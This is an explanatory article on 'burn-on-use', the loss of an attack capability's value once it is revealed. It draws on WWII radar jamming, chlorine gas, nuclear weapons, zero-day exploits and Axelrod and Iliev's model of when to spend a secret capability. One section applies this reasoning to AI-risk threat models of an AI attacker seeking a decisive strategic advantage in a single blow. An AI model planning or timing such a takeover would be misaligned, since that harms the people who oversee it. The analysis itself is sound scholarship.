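# Burn-on-use: how attack capabilities lose their power once they are revealed

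## What does it mean for an attack to be used up?

Burn-on-use means that an attack capability loses future value when it is used, because using it reveals it and prompts a countermeasure. The attacker's advantage depends partly on the defender's ignorance, and the first use removes some of that ignorance. A software company that learns of a secret flaw in its product fixes it. Health authorities that detect a new pathogen start work on a vaccine, and people who have heard of a particular fraud may be harder to cheat.

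The idea applies beyond computers. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats double agents, spies, cracked codes and new weapons as cases of one problem: achieving surprise usually puts the means of surprise at risk, so the owner has to choose between using it now and keeping it for a more important occasion. Smeets, in *A Matter of Time*, calls the power of cyberweapons to do harm transitory. How long it lasts depends, in his account, on the flaw, the access and the payload, and on who is attacking and who is defending. In the debate on AI risk, the same idea supports the stronger claim that an attacker, human or AI, with an edge in one narrow domain must win in a single blow and is therefore more likely to fail.

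### Window, 1942 to 1944

During the Second World War, British bombers attacked German cities mostly at night, so the German defence needed radar to find them. Crews on the ground used radar sets called Würzburg to aim searchlights and anti-aircraft guns. Controllers also used Würzburg to track bombers and guide night fighters by voice towards individual targets. From 1942 the fighters carried their own small radar, Lichtenstein, for the final approach.

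"Window" was the British code name for a cheap way to confuse enemy radar. In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill describes strips of paper with metal on one side, like a chocolate bar wrapper. When the strips were cut to the right length for the enemy's wavelength, a bundle weighing a few pounds fluttered down as a cloud and returned an echo much like a bomber's. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, had suggested the idea in 1937, and secret trials succeeded in early 1942.

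The Chiefs of Staff approved Window in April 1942 and then withdrew their permission. Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, had pointed out that the foil would blind not only the radar that aimed the guns but also airborne radar, which British night fighters also relied on. If German bombers copied Window, Britain might face another Blitz with a weaker defence.

German engineers also knew the principle, which they called Düppel. According to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, the test results of 1942 so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that he forbade further experiments, even on protection against it. But *Düppel considerations*, a web page that summarises a German wartime chronology, records that a section of the air ministry called for immediate work on protection in October 1942, and that a test station reported on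 foil jamming the following January. The ban was probably less complete than O'Dell describes, though little of the work can have reached the radar sites by the summer of 1943.

The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* says both sides held back from using Window because neither could be sure that the other knew about it. This only partly explains Britain's restraint. Window had already become common gossip in the Royal Air Force and inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*, and in October 1942 an air intelligence report called it "certain" that the Germans understood the principle. After that, Britain held Window back because it feared retaliation.

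Delaying the use of Window meant losing more bombers. In March 1943 the Air Staff estimated that Window would save 35 per cent of the aircraft being shot down, on the generous assumption that radar-controlled guns and fighters would then achieve nothing. By July the Chiefs of Staff reckoned that 286 lost bombers and their crews, a quarter of the force's first-line strength, might still have been flying if the force had used Window from 1 April. Meanwhile the German bomber force had shrunk so much that it had little to retaliate with. At a conference on 15 July Churchill took responsibility for using Window, and the first use came nine days later.

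On the night of 24 July 1943 Bomber Command sent 791 aircraft to Hamburg, each under orders to drop one bundle of foil a minute. O'Dell puts the total at 92 million strips, enough to imitate about 11,000 bombers. British listeners heard German controllers shouting in confusion, and bomber crews watched searchlights wave aimlessly. Twelve aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, failed to return, compared with 7.2 per cent in a raid on the same city in similar weather a year earlier. Bombing over the following nights killed some 40,000 people in Hamburg.

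The defence began to recover within days. Losses in the next three raids on the city were 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent, though four raids are too few to tell whether the rise came from adaptation, weather or luck. German controllers could no longer follow single bombers, but they could locate the whole stream of aircraft from the foil cloud. They began to broadcast a running commentary on its position, and fighter pilots flew into the stream and searched by eye. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare dates the first commentary to 27 July, three nights after Window appeared. Single-engined fighters also hunted over the targets by the light of searchlights and fires, a desperate method in which many were lost in landing accidents. On 17 August, twin-engined fighters used the commentary in large numbers for the first time to attack the stream, and the British lost 7 per cent of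 the force.

New equipment took longer. *Düppel considerations* lists demonstrations of a modified Würzburg on 10 August and a better version on 11 September. *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)* explains that one device detected the target's speed from the change in radio frequency caused by its motion (the Doppler effect), and another let the operator hear the flicker that a turning propeller adds to the echo. Drifting foil has neither an aircraft's speed nor a propeller. The remedy for night fighters was a new radar, SN-2, on a frequency that the existing foil did not affect. Most of them had it by early 1944, according to O'Dell.

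Window's effect over the whole period is less clear than its effect on the first night. The missing rate over Germany fell from 4.7 per cent of sorties in the preceding campaign against the Ruhr to 4.1 per cent between the first Hamburg raid and the middle of November. These figures do not support Churchill's claim that for some months bomber losses "dropped to nearly half", though they probably understate Window's effect, because the German night-fighter force was growing and many of the later targets lay deeper in Germany. By January 1944 the average had climbed to 6.3 per cent, and on 30 March it reached 11.9 per cent in a raid on Nuremberg, the worst loss of the war.

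The defeat of Window accounts for only part of that rise, because German fighters and ground stations had also learned to track the radar signals that the British bombers sent out. Window still worked against the guns. When strong winds scattered both the foil and the bombers on 24 March 1944, the British attributed 50 of that night's 72 losses to radar-guided anti-aircraft fire. Eight months after its first use, Window had lost most of its value against fighters but kept a good deal of it against guns.

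Both sides had feared that the other would copy their foil. German bombers did drop their own from October 1943, but there were too few bombers for it to matter much over England. Copying is a separate problem from burn-on-use, because a copied weapon may still work well for its first owner, who now has to face it too.

### The terms

Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from computer security. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can take advantage of, like a weak spot that makes one model of bicycle lock spring open when someone knocks it. An *exploit* is a working method of taking advantage of a particular vulnerability, like the right way to knock that spot. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no fix has been released, or an exploit for one. The weak spot and the knock are both zero-days until the manufacturer offers a better lock.

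A *patch* is a software change that removes a vulnerability, and it works only where someone installs it. Similarly, a new lock from the manufacturer doesn't protect a bicycle until the owner fits it. A *countermeasure* is anything that reduces a known attack's effect, such as a patch, a vaccine, a filter or a warning. An owner who reads about the thefts and starts keeping the bicycle indoors has taken a countermeasure without changing the lock. The German controllers' running commentary was this kind of countermeasure, while the Doppler attachment was closer to a patch.

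The two remaining terms describe whole contests. A domain is *offense-dominant* if attacking successfully takes far fewer resources than defending, at least at first. Graffiti is an everyday example, because spraying a wall takes a can of paint and one minute, while its owner has to spend a morning scrubbing or post a guard every night. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Daily life has no real equivalent, but the last hour of a Monopoly game comes close, when one player has hotels on every expensive street and the other players' rolls hardly matter.

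### Four steps from use to loss

A used attack keeps its power until someone notices it, understands how it works, makes a countermeasure and gets it to the targets. Any of these steps can be slow or fail.

The German controllers noticed Window within minutes because their screens filled with false echoes. By contrast, an enemy may go on using a cracked code for years, because nothing breaks when its messages are read. Smeets suggests that the short life of cyberweapons may help explain why states deploy them less than espionage tools.

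Defenders can notice an attack long before they understand how it works. In December 1942 the British introduced Oboe, a system of radio signals from England that told a bomber crew when to release. The Germans could see how accurate the bombing had become, but for a time they suspected that agents had hidden homing beacons in the factories. They tried to jam the signals with little success until January 1944, when they brought down an aircraft with the equipment on board. O'Dell reports that within a week German transmitters were jamming Oboe effectively, and that the share of hits fell from 90 per cent to less than 25. The Germans did not need as long to understand Window, because their own engineers had tested the same foil.

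That earlier knowledge also sped up the development of a countermeasure. The first demonstration of a modified Würzburg came seventeen days after the first raid, but the test station had been considering the Doppler method since January at the latest. Seventeen days is therefore a poor guide to how fast a defence can respond to something it has never seen.

Delivery was the slowest part. German commanders had to reorganise the entire control system, which took about three months according to gyges.dk's *Luftwaffe night fighter control methods*, and factories had to build new radars. Weapons and Warfare reports that Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the night fighters in 1943, later judged the British timing exactly right, because German industry could probably have produced large numbers of resistant radars earlier in the war but had hardly any spare capacity by July 1943. If he was right, many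 radars went without a countermeasure that engineers knew how to make.

The *response time* is the time from an attack's first use until countermeasures protect most remaining targets. Window had no single response time. The controllers' new methods took days to weeks and the fighters' new radar took about half a year, while many of the guns were still vulnerable in the spring of 1944. A capability can also expire without being used, as the gossip about Window shows. Theorists of timing therefore use two separate probabilities. *Persistence* is the probability that a capability will still work in the next period if it is not used now, and *stealth* is the probability that it will still work if it is.

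### The argument for a single blow

The argument from the debate on AI risk concerns an attacker with one strong capability in one narrow domain. The attacker may be a person, a state or an AI system.

1. The capability works only while defenders are ignorant of it.
2. Using it reveals it.
3. Countermeasures arrive before the attacker has won.
4. The attacker cannot replace the capability in time.
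5. So the attacker must win in one blow.
6. That blow cannot be rehearsed.
7. So the attempt is riskier than the capability suggests.

An attacker has to rely on a single blow only if all four of the opening premises hold. The attacker can repeat the attack if the weapon still works on a fully informed defender, as a bomb does, or if the victims never find out what happened to them. If countermeasures take a year and victory takes a month, the attacker has time for many blows. An attacker can also replace the exposed capability. The British did this with Oboe by moving to new wavelengths at once and leaving the old signal running as a decoy, which fooled the German jammers for more than six months.

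The attacker also can't fully rehearse against the real target beforehand, because the rehearsal would itself be a use and would reveal the capability. The attacker has to rely on trials under other conditions and on guesses about how the defender will behave. The British had tested their foil, and their experts expected it to cut losses by more than a third. On the first night it did far better than that. Over the next four months, though, the recorded loss rate was only about an eighth lower than before, partly because the defence changed its methods in ways that no trial in Britain could have shown. An attempt is "riskier than the capability suggests" in the sense that performance against an unprepared defender overstates the chance that the whole attempt succeeds.

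How much it matters that a capability loses its power also depends on the attacker's goal. Bomber Command was fighting a war of attrition, so a device that saved crews for a few months was worth having even though the defence recovered. An attacker that seeks a decisive strategic advantage needs its one attack to leave the victims unable to recover and organise a response.

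## Which attack capabilities depend on secrecy, and which do not?

The single-blow argument assumes that a capability works only while defenders don't know about it, which is true of only some attacks. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a new tank, which still works after the enemy has learned about it, with reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea's engineers understood which weaknesses those methods relied on, they could fix the weaknesses, and the methods might stop working altogether. Green and Long call such a capability *clandestine*.

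Revealing an attack ends the defender's ignorance but leaves any physical destructiveness intact, so an attack depends on secrecy to the extent that it relies on that ignorance. A burglar who knows that a back door doesn't lock loses the advantage when the owner finds out and calls a locksmith. Knowing that sledgehammers exist does little to help the owner against a burglar who uses one. Many attacks rely on both ignorance and force, as when the burglar with the sledgehammer waits until the family is on holiday.

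### What an attacker can hide

An attacker may hide that a capability exists, how it works, or where and when the attack will come. One use rarely reveals all three. The attacker can also renew secrecy about time and place with each attack. A bomber force that has attacked one city can still surprise the next, because it chooses a new target for each raid. But once a defender understands a method, that knowledge applies to every later attack that uses it.

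American stealth aircraft, which return very little radar echo, show that an owner can reveal one secret and keep another. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how. Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. The deception may have helped delay such a system, but their account of it relies partly on one of its architects, and Soviet engineers might have been slow to counter stealth even if they had known the truth. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, in its case studies of how a state can publish some facts about a weapon and withhold others.

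### Four attacks after their discovery

A zero-day exploit depends almost completely on secrecy. The defender usually knows that the software has flaws, but not which one the attacker has found. Once the flaw is discovered, the manufacturer can write a patch and send it to millions of customers at little extra cost. Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons* gives this as one reason the comparison with weapons is forced, since nobody can patch the weakness that a bullet exploits. Manufacturers can also fix a flaw before anyone has used it in an attack, which disarms every government and criminal who was saving an exploit for it. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) therefore treats states' rules for handling such flaws as a practical form of disarmament, which they mostly pursue alone through domestic policy.

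Chlorine gas is a harder case for the premise that attack capabilities lose their power once they are revealed. On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres released 160 tons of it, according to the Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015), and the wind carried the cloud into the Allied trenches. The gas overwhelmed two French and Algerian divisions along four miles of front. *Second Battle of Ypres begins* suggests that the Germans did not take full advantage of this, perhaps because the effect shocked them too. Canadian and British troops closed the gap.

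Tear gas was first used in August 1914, according to *Gas Mask Development During WWI*, a timeline from the OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons. But the Allied soldiers at Ypres had no protection against a lethal cloud and did not expect one.

Once the Allies had faced chlorine, the basic remedy was obvious, because factories that handled such gases already used simple respirators, as did warships whose batteries could leak chlorine. Volunteers in Britain sewed more than a million cotton-wool pads for the mouth and nose, which were sent out in late April. Scientific American's *Defense against Poison Gas, 1915* explains that the pads failed because they could cope with a short exposure to thin gas but not with hours of it in battle, and because they left the eyes uncovered. Better equipment took months, but by December the British had a treated hood, the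 P Helmet, in time for the first German attack at Ypres with phosgene, another lethal gas. Respirators with a separate filter box followed in 1916, as 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* recounts.

Chlorine was as dangerous to a soldier without a mask in 1916 as in 1915, but masks were cheap enough to give to a whole army. Chemists responded with new gases, including mustard gas in July 1917, which burned skin that masks did not cover. Gas therefore continued to injure soldiers, but it did not decide the war. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* attributes this to the wind as well as masks, so burn-on-use is only part of the explanation. Chlorine could kill defenders who knew about it, but the German army probably had its best chance of using it to break the front on the first day.

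Nuclear weapons kept their power after the world learned of them. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later, and the second bomb did not need a new secret. Other governments now knew that such a weapon was possible and worth building, but this knowledge hardly helped them protect a city. Shooting down bombers, digging shelters and trying to intercept missiles may each save lives, but a defence of cities has to stop nearly every weapon, because a single one that gets through can kill tens of thousands of people, whereas a faulty gas mask kills one soldier.

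Governments relied mainly on the threat of retaliation, which discourages a nuclear attack but does not make one less destructive. The American nuclear stockpile kept growing long after the weapons had been revealed. The American Naval Submarine League puts it at 1,000 weapons in 1955 and 18,000 in 1960. Secrecy still mattered for one part of the arsenal, the submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Such a submarine is safe from attack only while the enemy cannot find it, so its owner has to hide its location but not its capabilities.

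A computer attack can also remain effective after it is discovered. One example is the distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with so many requests that it can no longer answer genuine visitors. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets (2018) attributes one such attack on Georgia to Russia, in July and August 2008, as Russian troops were entering South Ossetia. It first hit news and government websites and later spread to schools, banks, businesses and Western media. Smeets says the attack made it harder for Georgia to command its forces and deliver supplies.

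Victims of a traffic flood notice it at once and easily understand it, yet there may be no flaw for them to patch. They have to filter the traffic or have enough capacity to absorb it. A large company can buy both in advance, but a small newspaper may not be able to afford them. The attacker can use the same method again the next day, and a bigger flood may overwhelm a defence that coped with a smaller one.

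### Why cyberweapons expire

Most of the worry about attack capabilities losing their power concerns weapons that rely on hidden flaws, rather than flooding attacks. Smeets argues in *A Matter of Time* that the transitory power of cyberweapons sets them apart from other weapons in both degree and kind.

Cyber capabilities differ from other weapons in degree because their power tends to last a shorter time. Other weapons also become obsolete, but often over decades. The newest nuclear weapon designs in the American arsenal, for example, were about 25 years old in the mid-2010s. The difference in kind is easiest to see in how the capabilities decline. In *#ScholarSunday with Max Smeets*, an interview on the website of CISAC, a Stanford research centre, Smeets explains that planners usually model a conventional weapon as deteriorating gradually, so they can estimate when it will need replacing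 and budget for it. An exploit can work perfectly until someone discovers it and then quickly lose its usefulness. He compares it to salmon in the fridge, which its owner is more likely to eat today if it will go off tomorrow, except that nobody has a good idea of an exploit's best-before date.

An exploit's owner does not control when the flaw is patched. A researcher may find and report the same flaw, or another attacker may expose it through careless use, leading to a patch. This limits the exploit's persistence as well as its stealth.

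Smeets makes six propositions about what affects a cyberweapon's lifetime. The type of vulnerability matters because a company can update software within days but cannot easily change a chip in machines it has already sold. Access can be lost even if the flaw remains, for example when an office replaces the one computer the attacker came in through. The payload, the part of the program that does the harm, also matters because one that wrecks machinery draws attention, while one that quietly copies files may keep doing so for years.

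How long an exploit stays useful also depends on who is attacking and who is defending. A criminal gang that uses an exploit against everyone it can reach will probably lose it sooner than an intelligence service that saves it for a handful of targets. The Equation Group, an espionage group linked to the American National Security Agency, stayed hidden for about 14 years before the security company Kaspersky exposed it in 2015. A defender with skilled staff is likely to find an intruder and install a patch sooner than one with a single overworked technician, so the same exploit can be useless against a bank and still work against a village clinic.

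These propositions identify what to look for, but they don't give lifetimes in days or years. They also show how much the word "cyberweapon" covers, and Smeets said in the interview that he had dropped the term from his forthcoming work. The argument that capabilities lose their power once revealed is strong for an exploit that uses a single flaw in software whose users update it, but weak for a traffic flood.

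If Smeets is right, the short lifetimes of these capabilities favour great powers. A state that depends on one exploit can suddenly lose its whole capability, whereas a state with a large programme can lose one exploit and carry on. In *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations*, Smeets notes that keeping such capabilities effective takes constant effort. The effort is especially great for a state that wants to be able to disrupt enemy forces in several possible conflicts, because it needs a separate capability for each.

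### When revealing a secret pays

Keeping a weapon secret preserves its value in a fight but gives up its political effect, because an enemy cannot fear a weapon it does not know about. Green and Long take their title from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but fails to tell anyone in time. An enemy may not believe a state that only announces a secret capability, but a demonstration may teach the enemy enough to build a countermeasure. An attacker who hoped to win by blackmail with a single zero-day would face the same difficulty.

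Scholars had mostly concluded that states keep clandestine capabilities secret. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that revealing them can benefit the owner in a long peacetime rivalry, if the owner could replace the capability and the rival might be unable to respond. Long explained the reasoning in a 2021 International Security podcast, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may scare the rival into backing down, but unless the state secures a lasting gain, the rival can repair its weaknesses and reopen the dispute two years later. Revealing offers more in a long rivalry, because the owner can influence which forces the rival builds.

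Two Cold War episodes illustrate the choice between concealing and revealing a capability. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear forces. Soviet engineers could probably have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep it secret. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the American government revealed that it had intercepted the pilots' radio traffic, to prove that Soviet leaders were lying. The United States had other ways of listening, and new procedures and encryption would have cost the Soviet air defence forces a great deal.

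The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to find Soviet ballistic missile submarines. In the 1960s the US Navy could track many of them, and American leaders valued this as a rare source of warning that a major war was coming. They believed that Soviet designers could soon make the submarines harder to find, so they kept the capability very secret. John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union with accomplices in the US Navy, revealed it. According to Long, the Soviet navy then changed its whole submarine programme, building longer-range missiles and keeping the submarines close to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of the lost capability.

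By the 1980s American officers were much more open about the capability, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines however much the Soviets knew about American methods. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviet Union that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The case fits the theory well, but the navy did not simply switch from secrecy to openness. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) found that official statements since 1970 would already have led a reasonable analyst to conclude that Soviet ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) were targets. The intention was therefore fairly plain while the navy was still hiding how well it could carry it out. Holmes's review of the article, *Article Review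 145* (2020), also connects the Soviet withdrawal to better missiles, better Western tracking in general and a long-standing Soviet preference for defence. The espionage probably hastened a change that also had other causes.

Revealing a capability also risks spreading the technology, an objection that Allison and Herzog raise against Green and Long in *Correspondence* (2020). A rival that cannot block a method may still be able to copy it, and so may states outside the original contest. The theory can account for part of this, because an owner deciding whether to reveal a capability can consider how quickly others could build it as well as how quickly they could counter it. But one consideration may favour revealing the capability while the other favours concealing it. Nuclear weapons were almost impossible to counter, which favoured openness by the logic of *Conceal or Reveal?*, yet the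 Soviet Union had tested its own by 1949.

Copying can also be much faster than that. Military History Online's *The Second Battle of Ypres* reports that some German commanders had warned before the battle that using gas would push the Allies into developing it. In September 1915 the British released chlorine at Loos using the German method. A copy of an exploit can be a text file that takes seconds to send.

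### Ignorance and countermeasures together

Revealing an attack capability weakens it only when the defender can act on the knowledge. Chlorine did not depend on the enemy's ignorance, but it lost much of its value after the first attack because armies could afford masks. American submarine tracking exploited a weakness in its target that was so hard to remove that, by the 1980s, the United States could discuss the tracking openly.

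Armed Forces Journal's *Secret weapons cyberwar* calls this "fragility" and treats it as a matter of degree. A very fragile weapon becomes obsolete soon after its first use, whereas chaff, the modern name for Window, only moved the contest to a new stage. The table sorts the main cases by how much they depend on ignorance and whether the defender has a workable remedy. Pathogens fit the table poorly because they keep spreading after doctors have recognised them.

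| | Countermeasure quick and affordable | Countermeasure slow, costly or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| High dependence on ignorance: the attack needs a weakness that the defender has overlooked | A zero-day exploit for software that updates itself. It loses most of its value soon after discovery. | An exploit for a flaw in hardware, or American tracking of noisy Soviet submarines in the 1980s. It may stay useful for years after discovery. |
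| Low dependence on ignorance: the attack works by force, poison or sheer volume | Chlorine against an army with masks, or a traffic flood against a large and well-prepared company. It still harms anyone who lacks protection. | Nuclear weapons against cities, or a traffic flood against a small newspaper. The attacker can repeat it. |

As stated, the premise applies only to the exploit in the top left of the table. The single-blow argument can also cover chlorine if the premise is changed to say that the first use prompts a countermeasure defenders can afford and will adopt. The argument cannot cover the right-hand column, because an attacker who fails the first time can try again with the same weapon.

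## When does it pay to spend a capability that may work only once?

During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies who had changed sides. It used them to send Germany mostly harmless truths until the Germans trusted them, and in 1944 it used that trust to mislead Hitler about where the Allies would land in France. A lie on that scale could probably work only once. If the British had told one in 1942 to protect a single convoy, they might have had no trusted agents left for the invasion. Waiting too long was also a risk, because the Germans might have discovered that the agents had changed sides.

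Axelrod pointed out in 1979 that cracked codes and new weapons raise the same problem. A commander who acts on a decoded message risks showing the enemy that their code has been broken. Axelrod's notes record a dispute over whether the British let German bombers attack Coventry in 1940 to protect Ultra, their source of decoded messages. The writer Anthony Cave Brown claimed that they did, but the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn disagreed.

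The owner of such a resource can't know when the most important event will come, but can decide how high the stakes must be before the surprise is worth risking. The *stakes* are what the owner would gain by using the resource now. They depend on the resource as well as the event, so a secret about tanks has low stakes in an air battle, however much the battle matters.

Axelrod illustrates the threshold with a dice game in which the player can act on a roll or pay to stay in the game and wait for a better one. On average, a player who acts on every roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or higher wins $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3, because the waiting costs more than the six brings in.

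### The value of a secret

Axelrod and Iliev turned this reasoning into a formula in *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014). Their "resource" is a means of exploiting a vulnerability in a particular target's computers, and it may combine several zero-days with other help, such as an insider's. The model divides time into periods of about a year. In each period, the owner sees the current stakes, *s*, but knows only the probability of each future level.

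The owner uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold, *T*, and the average gain from a use is *G(T)*. If a die sets the stakes and the threshold is 5, the owner acts on a 5 or a 6, so the average gain is 5.5. *P* is the resource's persistence (its chance of lasting to the next period if it isn't used), and *S* is its stealth (its chance of lasting if it is used). The discount, *w*, accounts for later gains being worth less than immediate ones. At *w* = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

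Let *V* be the value of the resource before the owner learns this year's stakes. If the stakes reach the threshold, the owner collects *G(T)* and keeps a resource that has a chance *S* of still being worth *V* next year. If they do not, the owner collects nothing and keeps a resource with the better chance *P*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

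*V* appears on both sides because next year the owner will face the same choice again. To solve for it, write *q* for Pr(s ≥ T), the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and move every term with *V* to the left:

V × [1 − qwS − (1 − q)wP] = qG(T)

V = qG(T) / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)]

The first equation also shows why the owner should follow a threshold rule. Using the resource at stakes *s* is worth *s* + *wSV*, and waiting is worth *wPV*. The owner should therefore act when *s* is at least *w(P − S)V*, the future value they expect to lose by exposing the secret.

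One of the paper's examples has six equally likely levels of stakes, from 1 to 6, with *w* = 0.9, *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4. At a threshold of 3, the owner acts in two years out of three and gains an average of 4.5 each time. The top of the fraction is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the bottom is 1 − 0.72 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.52, so *V* is 5.77. This is the best threshold, but only slightly better than a threshold of 2, which gives 5.75. A threshold of 4 gives 5.43. The expected loss from exposure is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 2 are just too low to justify acting.

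Persistence and stealth both make a resource more valuable, but they have opposite effects on when to use it. When Axelrod and Iliev set stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold rose from 1 at a persistence of 0.1 to 4 at a persistence of 1. When they held persistence at 0.8 and raised stealth from 0.1 to 0.8, the best threshold fell from 3 to 1. When stealth equals persistence, using the resource adds no risk of losing it, so the owner has no reason to wait.

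### Durable and perishable secrets

In the purest form of burn-on-use, one use always destroys the capability, so *S* = 0 and the formula simplifies to *V* = *qG(T)* / [1 − *wP*(1 − *q*)]. A die is a poor model of international affairs, in which a few events matter far more than the rest, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, again equally likely. The table applies the simplified formula to these stakes with *w* = 0.9. The figures are new calculations and are not from their paper.

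| Lowest stakes at which the owner acts | Value if the unused secret never expires (P = 1) | Value if it has an even chance of surviving each year (P = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | **21.3** | 8.5 |
| 16 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 17.0 | **12.0** |
| 4 | 14.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The owner of the permanent secret should save it for the largest event, even though that means waiting six years on average. The owner of the perishable secret should use it as soon as the stakes reach 8. If that owner waited for stakes of 32, the secret would expire unused five times out of seven.

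Some attackers have no large event to wait for. A thief who sells stolen credit card numbers earns about the same from them in any month. When the stakes are constant like this, the best policy is to start using an exploit as soon as possible and keep using it for as long as possible. Criminals may therefore use exploits that an intelligence service would save, even if both value the future equally.

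A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that a defender is safe. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they face when stakes are low or moderate, because a patient attacker may be saving better ones. Axelrod similarly concluded in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

### Three decisions to attack

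Axelrod and Iliev compared their model with real decisions, including one that involved no computers. In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with a Japanese patrol ship near disputed islands, and Japan detained the captain. Two weeks later China stopped exporting rare earths, which makers of electronics and cars need. China supplied 97 per cent of world exports, and Japan bought half of them. Japan released the captain within three days.

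China never admitted a political purpose, but the timing made one obvious, and importing countries began to invest in production elsewhere. Until then they had been content to close their own mines and buy the cheaper Chinese supply, so the capability would probably have lasted for years if China had not used it. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a resource with high persistence and low stealth over too small an event.

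They seem to have judged the persistence correctly, but they probably underestimated the stealth. China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. The importers had noticed and understood the threat in 2010, but they had not built enough mines and refineries to remove it. In the model, a capability that the victim fully understands still has high stealth if the victim can't remove the vulnerability.

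The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, also had low stealth. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and cleaned up within days. Errors in the program suggested that its makers had rushed. Axelrod and Iliev explain the haste by high stakes, since Iran presumably wanted to show that it would respond to Stuxnet, the earlier sabotage of its nuclear programme. But nobody had measured those stakes beforehand, and if an early attack is taken as proof that the stakes were high, no early attack can count against the model.

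The same difficulty affects Axelrod and Iliev's account of Chinese espionage against American companies, which went on for years although targets often discovered it and the stakes were moderate. They suggest that China expected its methods to expire soon, or expected some victims to take years to notice. Either explanation would fit the formula, but so would a supply of new methods large enough that losing one hardly mattered.

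### When more people look for flaws

The model also predicts that owners will use their exploits sooner as more people search for vulnerabilities, which outsiders can check. More searching makes it more likely that someone else will find the flaw an owner is saving, so persistence falls and the best threshold falls with it. Axelrod and Iliev were thinking of the growing market in zero-days, but AI has since made the search much easier.

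In 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it would work with 40 partner organisations to find and patch such flaws. The forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asked whether the owners of secret exploits would now hurry to use them. The Cipher Brief expects companies and governments to find and patch flaws that intelligence services have held for years. There are also signs that flaws are being rediscovered faster. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.

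So far the rush to use zero-days has been small, if it has happened at all. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) measured both how many flaws were found and how many were used in attacks. According to TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), the number of flaws found each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but attackers exploited only 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025.

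The model predicts a rise, but more attackers or better detection could also have caused this one, and the count omits unnoticed attacks. Owners may also believe that their own exploits are safer than the average flaw. The figures don't refute the model, but they give little support to the idea that owners are using up their stockpiles.

### Four simplifications

The formula requires probabilities that an owner can only estimate. Axelrod and Iliev based a persistence close to 1 on a study in which researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of browser flaws over three years, a figure that may not hold when AI searches are cheap. How much an owner loses through a wrong estimate depends on the stakes. In the dice example, several thresholds give almost the same value. In the table above, an owner who mistakes a perishable secret for a permanent one will wait for 32 and get 8.5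 instead of 12.0. An owner who makes the opposite mistake gets 17.0 instead of 21.3.

A second simplification is that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's, though in a real crisis they often do. An owner facing stakes of 8 has reason to wait if they are rising toward 32 but to act if they are falling, so no single threshold covers both cases. Axelrod acknowledges that a threshold rule need not be best in a broader class of models. He also assumes that using the resource does not change the stakes, although a surprise attack may turn a quarrel into a war. The owner also cannot always choose when to act. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gives the example of a cyberattack that has to coincide with a ground invasion.

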